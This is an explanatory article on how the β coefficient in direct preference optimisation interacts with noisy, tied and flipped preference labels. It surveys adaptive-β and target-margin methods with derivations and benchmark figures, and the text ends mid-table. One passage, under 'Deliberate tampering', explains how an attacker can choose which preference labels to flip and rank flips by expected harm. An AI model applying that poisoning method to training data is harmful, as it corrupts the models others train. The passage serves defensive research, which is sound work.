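# Regularisation coefficients in direct preference optimisation and robustness to noisy preference pairs

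## How DPO learns from a pair, and how a pair can be wrong

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example is a preference pair: a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks one answer as better. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A coefficient, β, controls how far the model may drift from a fixed reference policy while it learns. The reference policy is usually a copy of the model as it stood before this stage of training. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model treated as a probability distribution over answers.)

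People and models that label preference pairs sometimes mark the worse answer as better, and sometimes the two answers are so close in quality that the label means little. Some researchers hold that a well-chosen β is enough to protect training from such pairs. Others want to change the loss, usually by adding a second coefficient. Which view is right depends on where β appears in the loss and on what is wrong with the pair.

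### From a reward to a loss

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect comparisons between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

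Fitting the reward model requires an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it.

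The reinforcement-learning step does not maximise the score alone. It maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers that π produces; it is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The penalty has two purposes, according to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. It keeps the model among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

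This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on post-training, derives line by line. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log[π / (π_ref × e^(r/β))]. That would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), repairs this and leaves behind a term, log Z(x), on which π has no influence. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

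π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. A smaller β makes the scaling steeper. With β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by e^10, or about 22,000. With β = 0.5, the factor is e^2, or about 7.4.

The formula is of little direct use, because Z(x), the partition function, is a sum over every answer the model could possibly give. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Solved for the reward, it reads

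r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of the two policies. Writing y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one, define the log-ratio margin

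h = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

This is how much more the trained model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference policy does. The scaled margin is z = βh, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the chosen answer is σ(z). Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ(βh)

Developers can minimise this loss by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed dataset, with no reward model and no sampling during training. The derivation assumes that the labels are draws from a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards the policy should recover, and it has no term for incorrectly recorded labels. The loss depends on the margin between the two answers, not on the probability of either answer alone. Lambert points out that the margin can widen while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected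 answer falls faster.

### What one pair does to the model

The effect of a pair on training shows up in the gradient of its loss:

−β × σ(−z) × [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

Gradient descent moves against this vector, so the bracketed term pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's probability down. The gradient weight σ(−z) sets how strongly the pair affects the update, and it is large when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. The leading β scales the whole update.

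When β = 0.1 and the model has already moved towards answer A, its log-ratio for A might exceed its log-ratio for B by 5. If the label correctly names A, then h = 5, z = 0.5, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.38. If the label has been flipped, then h = −5 and the weight is σ(0.5) = 0.62, about 1.6 times as large. This ratio is e^z, with z taken from the correct label, so it grows as the model favours the right answer more strongly. When the log-ratios differ by 20, the correct label's weight is 0.12 and the flipped label's is 0.88, more than seven times as large.

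DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model. This helps when the labels are correct, because those are the pairs the model has yet to learn. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they removed this weighting. But when some labels are wrong, the same weighting emphasises the mislabelled pairs, and the loss has no term to distinguish them from correctly labelled pairs that are hard to learn.

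Correctly labelled pairs can counteract mislabelled ones. Suppose the dataset held many comparisons like the one above, with 38% of the labels reversed. At h = 5, the correct labels would pull with a total force of 0.62 × 0.38 and the reversed labels would pull the other way with 0.38 × 0.62, so the margin would not move. DPO would have fitted the errors as a weaker preference. But a typical dataset has only one label for each pair, and DPO treats that label as certain, so the loss keeps falling as h grows, whatever the value of β.

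β appears twice in the gradient, and its two appearances do different jobs. Inside the sigmoid it fixes how large a margin must be before a pair loses its pull: at h = 5 a correct pair has weight 0.38 under β = 0.1 but only 0.08 under β = 0.5. In front of the sigmoid it acts like a learning rate. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, isolated this second job. At the start of training the model equals the reference policy, so h = 0, every pair has weight one half, and the slope of the loss with respect to h is exactly −β/2. Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent at four values of β between 0.0005 and 0.01. The size of the first gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2%, as the formula predicts. Those values are far below the ones most developers use, and adaptive optimisers such as AdamW,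 which rescale each step, hide part of the effect. Still, anyone who changes β at a fixed learning rate may be changing two things at once, which complicates any experiment that credits β with resistance to noise.

### Where DPO stands in 2026

DPO is no longer central to training the strongest models, a shift that Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 used DPO over six rounds, and open recipes such as Tülu 3 settled on supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Large-scale reinforcement learning became the main driver in 2025. In 2026, several leading developers train specialist models and distil them into one. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, since most laboratories now have the engineers to run methods that can achieve better results.

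Below that level, DPO is still used regularly, often as a cheap step before a more expensive one. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting frontier models for sovereign AI, describes two stages of DPO that give reinforcement learning a better starting point at much lower cost. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) goes through a short DPO run between distillation and reinforcement learning. The Japanese models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) had no reinforcement learning, and their last stage was DPO with β = 0.5 and roughly 150,000 pairs for each model. OpenAI offers DPO to customers as a service and lets them set β. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports runs of that service on GPT-4.1 mini with β at 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.

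Most DPO training now uses preferences from a strong language model instead of a person, according to Lambert. The LLM-jp developers, for example, sampled four answers to each prompt, had another model score them, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. A wrong label in such a dataset is more likely to come from a systematic error by the judging model than from a human annotator's careless mistake.

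### Kinds of noise

Researchers use "noise" for several different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) draw the broadest distinction in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, using film reviews as their example. Pairwise noise is a wrong ordering, where the label ranks a poor review above a good one. Pointwise noise is a fault in the answers themselves, such as reviews full of meaningless chatter, regardless of which one the label favours.

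Pointwise noise can affect DPO indirectly, through the reference policy. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues put the poor answers into the supervised fine-tuning data and left the preference pairs unchanged. A result about β and this kind of noise therefore concerns an unreliable reference policy, and applying it to a dataset with false labels requires further argument.

**Reversed labels.** The simplest model of pairwise noise supposes that each label flips with a fixed probability, the flip rate ε. If annotators would truly prefer an answer with probability p, the dataset shows that preference with probability

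(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2 this comes to 0.68. The flips pull every preference towards an even split, but they never reverse it as long as ε is below one half, so the majority label on a pair would still be right given enough labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) traces bad labels to disagreement between annotators, biases in judging models, and surface cues such as length or confident wording. Of these, only disagreement between annotators looks much like random flipping.

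A reversed label is also different from a minority opinion. If the Bradley–Terry model gives the more popular answer a 0.62 probability of being preferred, annotators will pick the other answer 38% of the time without making an error. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) has a separate heading for data from groups of annotators with different tastes, where both orderings may be sincere and there is no single correct label.

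**Near-ties.** Sometimes neither ordering is right. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) note that an annotation interface may force annotators to choose when they have no preference, which makes the label arbitrary. They place ties and reversals on a single scale by giving each pair a reliability w, the probability that its label reflects the true preference. A value of 1 means the label is sound, 0 means it is reversed, and ½ means it carries no information, regardless of the model's predictions. Cho and colleagues define ties more loosely, including pairs of equally good or equally bad answers as well as pairs on which the model's current margin gives too little evidence. This last condition depends more on the state of training than on the pair.

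Label errors are hardest to detect when the two responses are close in quality. Luo and colleagues proved a limit on detecting them from a single label. If correct and reversed labels are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible test, using the exact true scaled margin d, misjudges the label with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 38% for d = 0.5, the scaled margin in the worked example, and about 5% for d = 3. No loss function can overcome this limit, because the information is missing from the data. Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by discarding close pairs before training. The LLM-jp team kept a helpfulness pair only if the judge's scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed by at least 2.

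**Errors that depend on the pair.** A fixed flip rate assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead lets ε vary with the content. It estimates ε from the length of the two answers, the text's perplexity under the model (how improbable the text is, taken as a sign that it is hard to read), and the model's own reward margin. Even if the average flip rate across a dataset is low, ε can exceed one half for certain pairs, such as those in which a long and confident answer is wrong. The majority label on such pairs is false, and collecting more labels from the same source reinforces the error.

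**Deliberate tampering.** An attacker can choose which labels to reverse, without adding any pairs to the dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) starts from a property of the gradient that appears in the worked example. The true label pulled one way with force 0.1 × 0.38, the flipped label pulls the other way with force 0.1 × 0.62, and the two forces add up to 0.1, which is β. The sum is β at any margin, so flipping a pair always shifts its gradient by β times the bracket, however confident the model is. Where log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from the normalising term that cancels within a pair, the bracket is constant too, and one can rank flips by the harm they would do before training starts. In a full neural network the bracket changes as the model learns, so the ranking is approximate. An attacker can use it to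 choose targets, and a defender can use it to decide which pairs to drop or discount, though this loses some of the most informative unflipped labels along with the flipped ones.

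## The view that a well-chosen β is protection enough

Because β limits how far a model can move from its reference policy, a developer can set it high when the reference policy is trustworthy and low when it is not. On this view, developers should respond to noise by choosing β more carefully rather than by changing the loss. Wu and colleagues, who distinguish pointwise from pairwise noise, worked out the theory. They apply it only to pointwise noise and add a second coefficient, β′, for wrong labels. Other researchers go further and let β vary during training or from pair to pair.

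### DPO as a search within a fixed distance

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way to train on data that may misrepresent the conditions a model will meet. The developer considers every distribution within a set distance of the observed data (the radius) and minimises the loss on the least favourable one. Wu and colleagues noticed that the reinforcement-learning objective behind DPO takes a similar form if a hard limit replaces its penalty:

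maximise the average reward, subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ R

The policies that satisfy the limit form a "KL ball" of radius R around the reference policy. The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a penalty of β per unit of divergence, and to choose β so that the best policy's divergence is exactly R. The penalised and constrained problems then have the same solution, the reweighted reference policy π* from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, so choosing β amounts to choosing R.

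Here the reference policy takes the place of the observed data. A reference policy fine-tuned on poor answers is unreliable, and DPO searches the surrounding ball for a better one. Wu and colleagues call β a "noise reflector" because its best value depends on how far DPO has to search.

The parallel with robust optimisation is loose. In robust optimisation, an imagined adversary picks the distribution that hurts the model most, whereas DPO training picks the policy with the highest reward. A low β usefully lets the model move away from a bad starting point, but it does not protect against a bad outcome. The argument also depends on the reward being right. DPO infers the reward from the labels, so if many labels are wrong, a wider search makes it easier to reach a policy that fits those errors.

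### From a radius to a value of β

Wu and colleagues take a formula for the best β from a 2020 paper by Faury and colleagues:

β*(R) = √(Var[r] / 2R)

Var[r] is the variance of the reward over answers that the reference policy produces. The formula comes from the pricing problem. The right price is the β that minimises

βR + β log E[e^(r/β)]

where E is an average over the reference policy's answers. If the rewards are not too spread out compared with β, the second term is close to the mean reward plus Var[r]/2β. The first term grows with β and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when R = Var[r]/2β². Solving for β gives the formula. It is exact when the rewards follow a normal distribution and an approximation otherwise.

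If the variance is 1, a radius of 2 in natural-log units gives β = √(1/4) = 0.5, a radius of 8 gives 0.25, and a radius of 50 gives 0.1. Quadrupling the radius halves β. If the developer fine-tuned the reference policy on worse data, so that good policies lie at a distance of 32 instead of 8, the best β falls from 0.25 to 0.125. A noisier reference policy would therefore call for a smaller β.

However, the formula connects β to the radius, and the link between the radius and the noise is a separate assumption. Poor fine-tuning data may also increase the variance of the rewards, because the reference policy produces a mixture of good and bad answers. If the radius doubles from 8 to 16 while the variance doubles from 1 to 2, β stays at 0.25. The conclusion holds only if the radius grows faster than the variance. Developers who use DPO usually know neither number, since the method needs no reward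 model and sets no explicit radius. In practice they try several values of β, and can use the theory as a guide to whether to raise or lower it.

### Tests with an unreliable reference policy

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction on two datasets, leaving the preference pairs unchanged in both. The first was IMDb, a collection of film reviews. They trained GPT-2-large on it to write positive text, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. To control the quality of the reference policy, they mixed good samples from a fine-tuned GPT-2-large with poor samples from the original model in the supervised fine-tuning data.

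With β at 0.1, models that started from the better reference policy achieved higher reward at the same divergence. The gap closed once divergence passed about 10, which is consistent with the idea that a model can overcome a poor reference policy if it can move far enough from it. When all the fine-tuning text was poor, models trained with β = 0.01 did better than those trained with β = 0.1. Under the formula, a tenfold cut in β makes the radius a hundred times larger at the same variance, so this result supports the direction of the prediction but provides little evidence about its size.

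The second dataset was Anthropic HH, about 170,000 dialogues between people and an assistant. Each ends with two answers, one of which a person labelled as better. Wu and colleagues made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected answers for a varying share of the examples. They measured a win rate, the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one labelled as better. The β with the highest win rate fell as the share of rejected answers rose.

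Both experiments support trying a lower β when the reference policy is worse, but neither tests what happens when the labels are wrong. In the HH experiment, the reference policy had learned to produce rejected answers, and DPO then used pairs that marked those same answers as worse. These labels corrected the policy, and a low β let the model follow them. A low β would also let the model follow false labels. When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a separate IMDb experiment, lowering β failed to restore the lost performance.

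Another of their results gives more general support to the claim that β matters. DPO's penalty uses the KL divergence, but other measures of distance between distributions can replace it, and earlier work had suggested that some produce better-aligned models than others. On HH with β fixed at 0.1, the KL version had a win rate of 54.4%, and three alpha-divergence versions had win rates between 41% and 45%. When Wu and colleagues tuned β separately for each, the KL version rose to 55.4% and the other three rose to between 54.6% and 58.5%, with β as low as one millionth. Most of the apparent difference between the measures had come from using the wrong β. A value that works for one loss can be off by orders of magnitude for another, so comparisons that hold β fixed call for caution.

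### Changing β during training

One value of β has to serve every pair in a dataset, including pairs that differ greatly in what they can teach. The same team took up this problem in a companion paper. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, built three datasets from Anthropic HH:

- The low-gap dataset was HH as it stands, where the two answers are often close in quality.
- The high-gap dataset kept each chosen answer and replaced the rejected one with text from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open research model.
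- The mixed-gap dataset was half of each.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters at a range of values of β, for one pass through the data. On the low-gap dataset, low values worked best. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap dataset, a higher β tended to help. The mixed dataset showed no simple pattern. Wu and colleagues explain that low-gap pairs carry useful information, which a low β lets the model learn, while high-gap pairs carry little, and a low β leads the model to overfit them.

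None of the three datasets contains labels that the researchers deliberately reversed. "Quality" here means how much a model can learn from a pair, and a close pair counts as high quality. But Luo and colleagues proved that label errors are hardest to detect on close pairs. If the labels on such a pair favour one answer 62% of the time, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the margin at which DPO settles, from about 5, as in the earlier example, to about 10, so the model moves twice as far from the reference policy on the same weak evidence.

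**How the method works.** β-DPO measures the gap between two answers with the model's own scaled margin, M = β₀h, where β₀ is a base value, usually 0.1. It averages M over a batch of pairs and sets

β_batch = β₀ × [1 + k × (average M − M₀)]

M₀ is a running average of M over earlier batches, and k controls how strongly β responds. With M₀ = 0.5 and k = 0.6, a batch with an average margin of 1 gets β = 0.13, and one with an average of 0 gets β = 0.07.

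Before it computes β, the method discards a fifth of each batch. It draws the pairs to keep at random, with probabilities from a bell curve centred on M₀, so the pairs it discards tend to have extreme margins. Wu and colleagues regard a very high margin as a sign that the model has little left to learn from the pair, and a very low one as a sign that the label may be wrong. This filter is the part of the method most directly aimed at false labels, and it would work the same way with a fixed β.

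On HH, the full β-DPO method raised the largest model's win rate from 51.5% to 57.1%. Changing β alone gave 55.2%, and filtering alone gave 53.4%. Filtering helped the smallest model more, raising its win rate from 26.2% to 29.0%, while changing β raised it to 27.2%. For the middle model, changing β added less than one point of a total gain of almost six. Wu and colleagues found that filtering helped more on TL;DR, a dataset for summarising Reddit posts, than on HH, and they suggest that TL;DR is noisier. The best of the simpler filters they tried dropped the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients in each batch, and they attribute its success to flipped labels. If they are right, part of β-DPO's resistance to noise comes from removing pairs.

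**Why a batch and not a pair.** The same formula can give each pair its own β, but this made results worse. Wu and colleagues mixed high-gap pairs into the low-gap data in growing proportions and compared three ways of setting β:

| Share of high-gap pairs | Fixed β | β set per pair | β set per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 57.7% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 34.9% |

Setting β per batch helped in both cases but did not prevent the collapse at 40%. The paper attributes the failure of the per-pair version to outliers, which receive extreme values of β.

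The flipped pair from the earlier worked example, with h = −5, shows how this can happen. With β fixed at 0.1, its pull is 0.062, against 0.038 for the correct pair. Under the per-pair rule, with M₀ = 0.5 and k = 0.6 as before, the flipped pair's M is −0.5, which lowers its β to 0.04 and its pull to 0.022. The correct pair keeps its β of 0.1, so it now has the stronger pull. The lower β reduces the influence of pairs that contradict the model, even though a low β is supposed to permit bolder updates. This would help if those pairs were mislabelled but hurt if they were merely hard.

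If the model disagrees more strongly and M falls below about −1.2, β becomes negative and the loss pushes the model towards the rejected answer. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, lists negative values among the weaknesses of β-DPO. A single pair can reach that point much more easily than a batch average, which is probably one reason the batch version is steadier.

The gains may also have nothing to do with the KL ball. Wu and colleagues applied their rule to SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy. They trained Llama-3 8B and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general instructions. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 44.4% to 46.0%. In SimPO, β cannot set the distance from a reference policy, so the benefit must come from β's effect on the size of updates and on the margin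 at which a pair stops having much influence on training.

### An independent test

Rho reran β-DPO on the TL;DR data, with a newer and larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and about 98,000 pairs, to test Rho's own method, MADPO, which keeps β fixed. MADPO first trains a reward model to estimate the gap between the two answers in each pair, then multiplies the pair's loss by a weight that depends on that gap. The weights push the policy towards a larger gap than the estimated one on close pairs and a smaller one on obvious pairs. Rho compares this to using a low β on close pairs and a high β on obvious ones.

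Rho used separate validation data to choose each method's base β from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of summaries twice, with the order swapped. MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points against ordinary DPO, depending on the sampling temperature, but by only 2 to 11 points against β-DPO. Rho compared both baselines with MADPO rather than with each other, but the results suggest that β-DPO was well ahead of DPO with a tuned, fixed β. This is better evidence than the original comparison, in which DPO used a default β.

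Rho also tested the two halves of MADPO separately, measuring net win rates against the model before preference training. Ordinary DPO scored 42% to 45%. Training less aggressively on the obvious pairs alone raised this to between 48% and 52%, and training more aggressively on the close pairs alone raised it to between 80% and 83%. This agrees with the low-gap sweep in *β-DPO*, where aggressive training on close pairs also improved results on this kind of data.

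Rho warns that strong amplification can overfit noise in close pairs. If annotators prefer one answer 62% of the time and MADPO multiplies the gap by 4, the formula gives the policy a target preference of 88%. The experiments cover only one task and one family of models, so they do not show how serious this risk is. In one run, Rho reversed 30% of the labels, choosing pairs with large estimated gaps, but measured only whether the gradients remained stable.

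### Setting β for each pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to set β per pair without the instability, and their rule moves β in the opposite direction. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how well the model would separate the two answers in each pair if β were slightly lower or slightly higher. (Here ε is the size of the trial change in β, not the flip rate.) Training extra models would take too much compute, so the method approximates them from outputs that DPO has already computed. It moves the model's outputs a little further from those of the reference policy to imitate a lower β, and a little closer to imitate a higher one. It then lowers or raises the pair's β if that would separate the answers better. The average β over the batch becomes the starting point for the next step.

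Apart from some normalising terms, this test depends on the sign of h. When the model favours the chosen answer more than the reference policy does, moving further from the reference increases the separation, and β goes down. When the model favours it less, moving back towards the reference helps, and β goes up. Lee and colleagues confirmed on HH that the pairs that would receive a higher β had smaller margins on average. They see this as an advantage because a higher β enlarges the gradient, so the model learns more from confusing pairs, whereas β-DPO gives those pairs less weight. But h is also negative for a mislabelled pair when the model has moved against the wrong label, and this rule would then increase the gradient towards that label.

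ε-DPO did well on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers of other models. Llama-3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO. Lee and colleagues copied the β-DPO figure from the original paper, so their table is no second test of that method. Two rules that move β in opposite directions both improved on a fixed value, which makes it hard to accept either team's explanation on the strength of the win rates alone.

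β-DPO and ε-DPO both judge a pair by the model's current margin, which cannot distinguish a wrong label from a hard example. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP^2DPO*, bring in outside information. Before training starts, three language models read each pair and estimate how large the difference between the answers is and how confident they are that the label is right, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The method multiplies the two numbers and sets

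β = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence

A clear factual error, with a size of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, gets β = 0.22. A debatable difference in style, with a size of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.5, gets β = 0.06. The annotating models are instructed to assign low confidence to pairs that may be mislabelled, so this method does use β to guard against label errors.

He and colleagues describe a large β as a stronger update and a small one as closer anchoring to the reference policy, the reverse of the usual account. Each description matches one of β's two effects on the gradient, and the two effects matter at different stages of training. At the start, when the margin h is 0, a pair with β = 0.3 gets ten times the weight of one with β = 0.03. The weights are equal at a margin of about 10, and at a margin of 20 the pair with the smaller β gets about 14 times as much. An adaptive optimiser does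 not remove these differences, because it rescales the combined update without changing each pair's share. For a suspect label, the early stage matters more. While the margin still runs against the label, at h = −10 for instance, a β of 0.03 gives the pair about a seventeenth of the weight it would have at 0.3. This reduction disappears only if the model comes to fit the label anyway.

To see whether the annotations were worth the trouble, He and colleagues trained four models on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They compared their method with a single β, the best of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for each model, and with values drawn at random for each pair. The default version of their method combines all three annotators and three sets of instructions. They also tried other combinations and reported the best one for each model. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

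| Model | Random β per pair | One tuned β | Default version | Best version for that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 6.02 | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.35 | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.02 | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 32.57 | – | 31.23 |

The default version beat random values on all three models where He and colleagues tried both, so the annotations carry some information. It did not beat a single tuned β on any of them. The best version beat the tuned β on two models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points, but He and colleagues chose it using the same benchmark scores they report, which favours it. They chose the single β the same way, but from only three values. On ordinary data, then, a developer who tries three values of β can expect about the same result as one who pays to have every pair annotated, though the annotations can be reused for each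 new model without another search. He and colleagues reversed no labels in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the annotators' doubts would help more on a dataset with many errors.

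## The view that training needs a finite target for each pair

The DPO loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin h grows, so it has no minimum at a finite margin, whatever the value of β. Some researchers conclude that the loss should contain a target margin, a finite value of h at which a pair's gradient falls to zero. This would limit how far a wrong label could move the model.

### Why β drops out of the optimum

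The argument comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They considered policies that maximise

average of Ψ(P) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here P is the probability that annotators prefer the policy's answer to some other answer, Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and τ corresponds to β. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(P) = log[P/(1 − P)] gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. These log-odds have no upper limit. Raising P from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine, and so does raising it from 90% to 98.8%, so the objective rewards both improvements equally.

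If annotators always prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry model can match that probability of 1 only with an infinite gap between the two rewards. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by e^(gap/β). An infinite gap makes this factor infinite for any finite β, whether 0.01 or 100, so B's optimal probability is zero.

Unanimous preferences are common in datasets, even though they may be rare among people. If 80% of annotators prefer A, three independent labels will all agree about 52% of the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. That single label will favour B 20% of the time, in which case the DPO optimum gives zero probability to the answer that most annotators prefer.

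Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for whole datasets in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assumed that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each answer. Every minimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite margin on every pair, for any β above zero. A real language model shares its parameters among answers, so the assumption is crude, but Fisch and colleagues consider it more realistic than it looks because models have billions of parameters and most pairs have only one or a few labels.

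The problem comes from combining the DPO loss with all-or-nothing labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single well-defined optimum when it trains on the underlying preference probabilities instead.

### What holds training back in practice

RLHF relies on the same Bradley–Terry model, but this problem affects it less. Azar and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model. Its ideal rewards would also be infinite, but developers regularise the model, so it underfits the labels and produces finite rewards that the KL penalty can counterbalance. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

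Early stopping can also keep margins finite. If gradient descent could move h freely, the scaled margin z = βh would grow only with the logarithm of training time, because the gradient weight shrinks exponentially as z rises. Once z is large, doubling the training time adds about 0.69 to z, or about 7 to h when β = 0.1. A developer who stops after one pass through the data may never get close to the degenerate optimum.

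However, all pairs must share one stopping time. Fisch and colleagues studied a toy model that ignores word order and found that the chosen answer loses probability faster when the two answers share most of their words. Any single stopping time is therefore too late for these pairs or too early for others. Noise makes the stopping time even harder to choose. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses training under practical conditions and finds that the damage from randomly flipped preference labels depends on how the data is structured and how training proceeds.

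### IPO: a squared loss with a fixed target

Azar and colleagues preferred to change the objective. They replaced the log-odds with the probability itself, Ψ(P) = P, and called the result identity preference optimisation (IPO). Since P cannot exceed 1, the KL penalty keeps its force even when a preference is unanimous. The derivation that produced DPO's optimal policy now gives a margin of

h* = (P_A − P_B) / τ

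where P_A and P_B are the average chances that A and B beat an answer drawn from the policy that generated the data. This margin can never exceed 1/τ.

To learn it from labels, IPO regresses h on 1/τ when the first answer in a pair wins and on 0 when it loses. Each pair enters the loss in both orders. With the winner first, the squared error is (h − 1/τ)². With the loser first, the margin is −h and its target is 0, so the squared error is h². The average of the two is

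½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term is a constant and has no effect on training. A pair's gradient is therefore zero at h = 1/(2τ), which is 5 when τ = 0.1, and if the margin exceeds this value, training reduces it.

Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on bandit problems in which the policy chooses among a few fixed answers with no prompt. In the simplest, there are two answers, A and B, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and A is always preferred. DPO's optimal policy always chooses A, whatever the value of its coefficient. IPO's optimal policy chooses A with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 99.3% at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10.

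They also trained small policies by gradient descent for 18,000 steps, repeating each run with ten random seeds. In one dataset, each possible pair from three answers appears once and the labels form a consistent ranking. DPO moved all the probability to the top answer at every setting, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was large. In another example, DPO drove the probability of an answer that never won to zero, and IPO lowered it gradually as τ fell. The dataset printed for this example leaves that answer out of every comparison, which is probably a misprint, since neither loss would then act on it directly.

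The examples show that τ can restrain a policy where DPO's coefficient cannot. They involve no language model and contain no labels known to be false. Azar and colleagues left tests at the scale of language models to later work.

IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, whether the chosen answer is far better or barely better. Rho points out that this strengthens the signal from close pairs and weakens it from obvious ones. When τ = β, the target corresponds to a scaled margin of 0.5, which is a 62% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. That is too low when the rejected answer contains a plain factual error and too high when the two answers are nearly tied.

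Uniform targets can also conflict with each other. Suppose the data rank C above B and B above A. With τ = 0.1, IPO sets margins of 5 between neighbours and 10 between C and A. A third label that ranks C above A adds another target of 5, and the least-squares fit then reduces the margin between C and A to 6.7, even though the new label agrees with the other two. Fisch and colleagues proved that this happens for rankings of any length.

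### cDPO: a smoothed label

A different remedy keeps DPO's loss and softens the label. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a note in 2023. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε and adds, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes it, the DPO loss under the flipped label:

−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh)

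The slope of this loss with respect to h is β[σ(βh) − (1 − ε)]. It reaches zero when the model's predicted preference equals 1 − ε, that is, when

h = (1/β) × log[(1 − ε)/ε]

With ε = 0 the formula gives an infinite margin and the loss is ordinary DPO. The three losses compare as follows:

| Loss | Target margin | Value at β = τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | none |
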